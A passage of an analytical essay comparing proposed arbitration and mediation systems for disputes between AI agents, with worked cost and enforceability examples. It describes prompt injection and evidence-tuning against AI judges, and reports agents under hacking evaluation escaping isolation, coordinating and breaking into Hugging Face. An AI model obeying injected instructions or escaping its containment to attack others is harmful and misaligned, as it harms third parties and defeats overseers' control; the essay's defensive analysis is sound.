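There seems to be little reason for the hotel to lose anything, since it supplied the room that the company's agent booked and the confusion was between the company and its own agent. The Model Law would hold the company to the booking unless the hotel had reason to suspect a mistake. The draft would also require later arbitrators to cite or distinguish the decision, so a doubtful ruling in a $250 case could influence many others.

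*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), an earlier draft with a similar aim, specified how agents would file claims, exchange signed evidence and receive an award from human or AI judges. The draft expired in April 2026. Kotecha describes Consulate, Kotecha's own company, as the first to run the system in production but does not say how many cases it has decided. A sample data file in the draft lists a GPT-4 arbitrator with 15,420 completed cases, but only to illustrate the format.

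### Running the valve dispute through each system

The Legal Context Protocol would send the valve companies to whichever institution their terms named. Arbitrators' fees vary widely, but one who charged $500 an hour and spent 40 hours on the case would cost $20,000, or about 6 per cent of the $340,000 difference between the two companies' figures. That would be reasonable for a careful decision, though the protocol would not make the arbitrator any faster.

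Internet Court's escrow might prevent the dispute. A buyer's agent that thought it was ordering 1,000 valves at $40 each would deposit $40,000, and a seller's agent expecting $380,000 should refuse to ship until it understood the difference. An escrow under Stone's draft would have the same effect. Exposing the mismatch before shipment, without needing a judge, is probably the most useful thing either system offers the valve companies.

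If $380,000 did end up in Internet Court's escrow, the judges could only give all of it to the seller or all of it to the buyer. They could not award the seller $40,000 for 1,000 valves, even if the buyer is right that this is what it owes.

Stone's draft does let arbitrators split the money. The valve order would go to a human panel for a filing fee of $1,000, with a decision due in 24 hours, which is very little time for a case this size. Code might settle the dispute before it reached the panel. If the buyer had signed a mandate with a limit of $50,000, a program would quickly determine that the order exceeded it and presumably refund the money. But if the seller had never seen the limit, a court might well hold the buyer to the order, so the program's result could differ from the legal one.

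Another problem is that the arbitrators' pay gives them an interest in the result. They receive 2 per cent of the transaction's value from the loser's escrow. That is $7,600 if they find that the order was for 10,000 valves, worth $380,000, but $800 if they find that it was for 1,000, worth $40,000. A fixed fee, agreed before the hearing, would avoid this.

### Thirty cents

If an agent paid 30 cents for a page of data and got the wrong page, Stone's draft would probably put the purchase in the lowest tier, where no dispute is possible. In the middle tier, the buyer would have to pay the $1 minimum to claim 30 cents. It would get the dollar back if it won. A losing buyer would forfeit 50 cents if it had brought new evidence and the whole dollar if it had not. To break even, the buyer would need at least a 63 per cent chance of winning with new evidence, or 77 per cent without it. The arbitrators'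 minimum payment of 50 cents is also more than the amount in escrow.

The buyer's time matters more than the fee, because someone who earns $30 an hour earns 30 cents in 36 seconds, barely enough time to read the complaint.

Internet Court's published instructions give no price for real cases. If it cost one cent for a model to read both sides' evidence, a panel of five would cost 5 cents, which is affordable in a 30-cent dispute. A final appeal to 1,500 models would cost $15, or 50 times the amount in dispute. The default deadline for evidence is seven days, so even if the models take only minutes to reach a verdict, it could come a week after the complaint.

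Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* accepts that deciding such disputes one at a time is uneconomic. It suggests checking the goods before the payment settles, keeping a record of each seller's reputation, or reconciling accounts in batches. Batches seem most promising for regular customers. If a company buys a million pages a month at 30 cents each and 2 per cent of them are wrong, it has lost $6,000, which is enough to justify one claim. After a single bad 30-cent purchase, the buyer should probably accept the loss and avoid that seller.

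### Can an agent agree to arbitration?

A company that agrees to arbitration largely gives up its right to go to court, and an agent's permission to buy valves does not obviously include permission to give up that right. FBT Gibbons asks how much of an agent's transaction reflects delegated discretion rather than assent that the law would recognise. The question is hardest at Level 1 of the Legal Context Protocol, where the agent's decision to proceed with the purchase is the only sign of consent.

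The protocol's makers point to the buyer's signature at Level 3 and a policy stating what the buyer's agent may accept. Stone's approach is better because the principal signs an arbitration mandate before the agent starts work. The mandate names the pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees, and later changes do not affect deals already under way. However, a company's mandate cannot bind its counterparty, and the draft does not explain which mandate applies if the two companies choose different pools.

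American courts, not arbitrators, normally decide whether the parties made an arbitration agreement. If the valve companies had signed a framework contract with an arbitration clause, an arbitrator could decide whether the order was for 1,000 or 10,000. If the clause appeared only in terms that the buyer's agent supposedly accepted, the buyer could first ask a judge to rule on whether it had agreed to arbitrate, and the companies would be back in the slow court process they wanted to avoid.

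### Evidence written to manipulate the judge

Internet Court's judges read text written by the parties, so a party could include instructions to them, such as to ignore the guidelines and decide in its favour. The Magentic Marketplace experiment suggests that stronger models resist such instructions better, but nobody has published a comparable test of Internet Court.

A persuasive argument is harder to filter out than an obvious instruction. A party that knows which models will decide its case can test 1,000 versions of its evidence on them and submit the one that wins most often, which it could not do with a human judge. GenLayer's main defence is to use different models, which makes this testing more expensive but not impossible.

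The party that submits second also has an advantage. The instruction file lets anyone look up what either side has submitted, and each side can submit only once, so the second party can answer its opponent's case without facing a reply. The designers could fix this by having each side submit a hash of its evidence first and reveal the text only after both hashes are in. Businesses might still object to publishing their prices and contracts.

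The judges may also be unable to tell whether evidence is genuine. An invented log pasted in as text looks the same as a real one. A signed order is better evidence, but a program has to check the signature, and the March version of Internet Court does not include such a program. Stone's draft requires signed submissions, though a party can still sign false evidence.

### When all the judges make the same mistake

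GenLayer justifies its panels with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If each judge is right more often than not, and the judges' errors are independent, a larger panel is more likely to be right. If the errors are independent but each judge is wrong more often than not, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong, as the table shows.

| Each judge is right | One judge | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
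|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 70% | 84% | 92% |
| 40% of the time | 40% | 32% | 25% |

If misleading evidence reduces each judge's accuracy to 40 per cent, an appeal to more judges therefore makes a wrong verdict more likely.

The assumption of independence is the weaker part of the argument, because AI models learn from similar text and may make the same mistakes. If one case in five contains something that misleads every model, no panel can be right in more than 80 per cent of cases, even with 1,500 members.

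A judge can also make the same mistake as one of the parties. Suppose the valve seller's agent reads "Agreed, please proceed" as an order for 10,000 valves, and most of the judges run on the same model as that agent. They may well read the reply the same way, and their agreement would look like confirmation of the seller's account.

GenLayer again responds by using a variety of models. Stone recommends choosing arbitrators with different operators, countries and model suppliers, watching for pairs that vote together too often, and sending a sample of decisions to an independent panel. These are good precautions, and the last is the most informative because it can reveal errors shared by all the original arbitrators. Neither design requires the judges to use different models from the parties, which would be a simple rule to add.

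### Would a court enforce the result?

If the money is already in escrow, the system pays the winner automatically, so the winner usually does not need a court. A court matters when the escrow holds too little or the loser wants its money back.

In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes written agreements to arbitrate enforceable in most commercial contracts. A court can set aside an award only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, evident bias, a refusal to hear important evidence, or arbitrators exceeding their powers. A plain mistake is generally not enough. Such limited review is fair when both companies have chosen an arbitrator they trust, but it would be risky with AI judges that nobody has tested on similar cases.

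The Act does not state that an arbitrator must be human, so a court could uphold or reject an award from a panel of models. Stone's draft bars companies that use the protocol from promising that a court will compel arbitration, and recommends legal advice in each jurisdiction. The draft covers only deals between American businesses for now, and lists a court challenge to its mandates as an open question for the trial.

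The New York Convention of 1958 matters if the valve seller is in another country. More than 170 countries have joined it, and their courts must generally enforce foreign arbitration awards. Appendix E of the Legal Context Protocol notes that this can make an award easier to enforce abroad than a court judgment. This advantage comes from the Convention, so a company could also get it with an ordinary arbitration clause.

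Internet Court's decisions would be harder to enforce under the Convention. A court can refuse to enforce an award if a party could not present its case, and a company limited to one submission of 10,000 characters might argue that it could not. Courts can also refuse on grounds of public policy, and some might do so if no person had reviewed the decision. French law on domestic arbitration has long required the arbitrator to be a natural person. The instruction file also identifies the parties only by their cryptocurrency addresses, so the winner would have to find out whom to pursue.

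The safest solution is to have a human arbitrator review the evidence and sign the award, as the American Arbitration Association does. Companies could also treat the AI's decision as part of their contract rather than as an arbitration award. Kotecha's draft includes a procedure of this kind called expert determination, in which an expert finds the facts and applies a formula the parties have agreed on. If the loser refused to pay, the winner would sue for breach of contract. This is slower than enforcing an award, but it avoids the question of whether software can be an arbitrator.

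### Mediation and the Hugging Face incident

All these systems assume that the parties made a deal. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that agents which were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that hundreds of them had joined the attack. The agents had not negotiated anything with Hugging Face, so there was no contract to interpret and no arbitration clause to rely on.

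In *AI-on-AI Incidents*, JAMS, which sells mediation and arbitration services, proposes mediation for disputes of this kind. A mediator helps the parties reach a settlement but cannot impose one. Engineers from both companies would meet neutral experts in joint technical sessions and try to agree on what happened, which they could do without making their trade secrets public. The companies could then sign commitments about how they test their systems and how quickly they warn each other when an agent crosses from one company's systems into the other's.

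Joint sessions could also help with ordinary deals. JAMS mentions a purchasing agent that interacts badly with another company's pricing system. If the valve companies' engineers compared their messages one by one in front of an expert, they might discover within a day that the buyer's last proposal never arrived. The lawyers would then argue only about who should bear the cost of the lost message.

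Nobody has to take part in mediation or hand over every record, so a company that knows its log is embarrassing has good reason to stay away. JAMS accepts that mediation cannot replace a forensic investigation, legally required reports, or the rights of people who aren't part of the mediation. The two companies could also agree on an account that suits them both but is wrong. An outside investigator with access to the original records could check the account, and the valve companies could provide for such an investigation in their framework contract, before they know which of them it will help.
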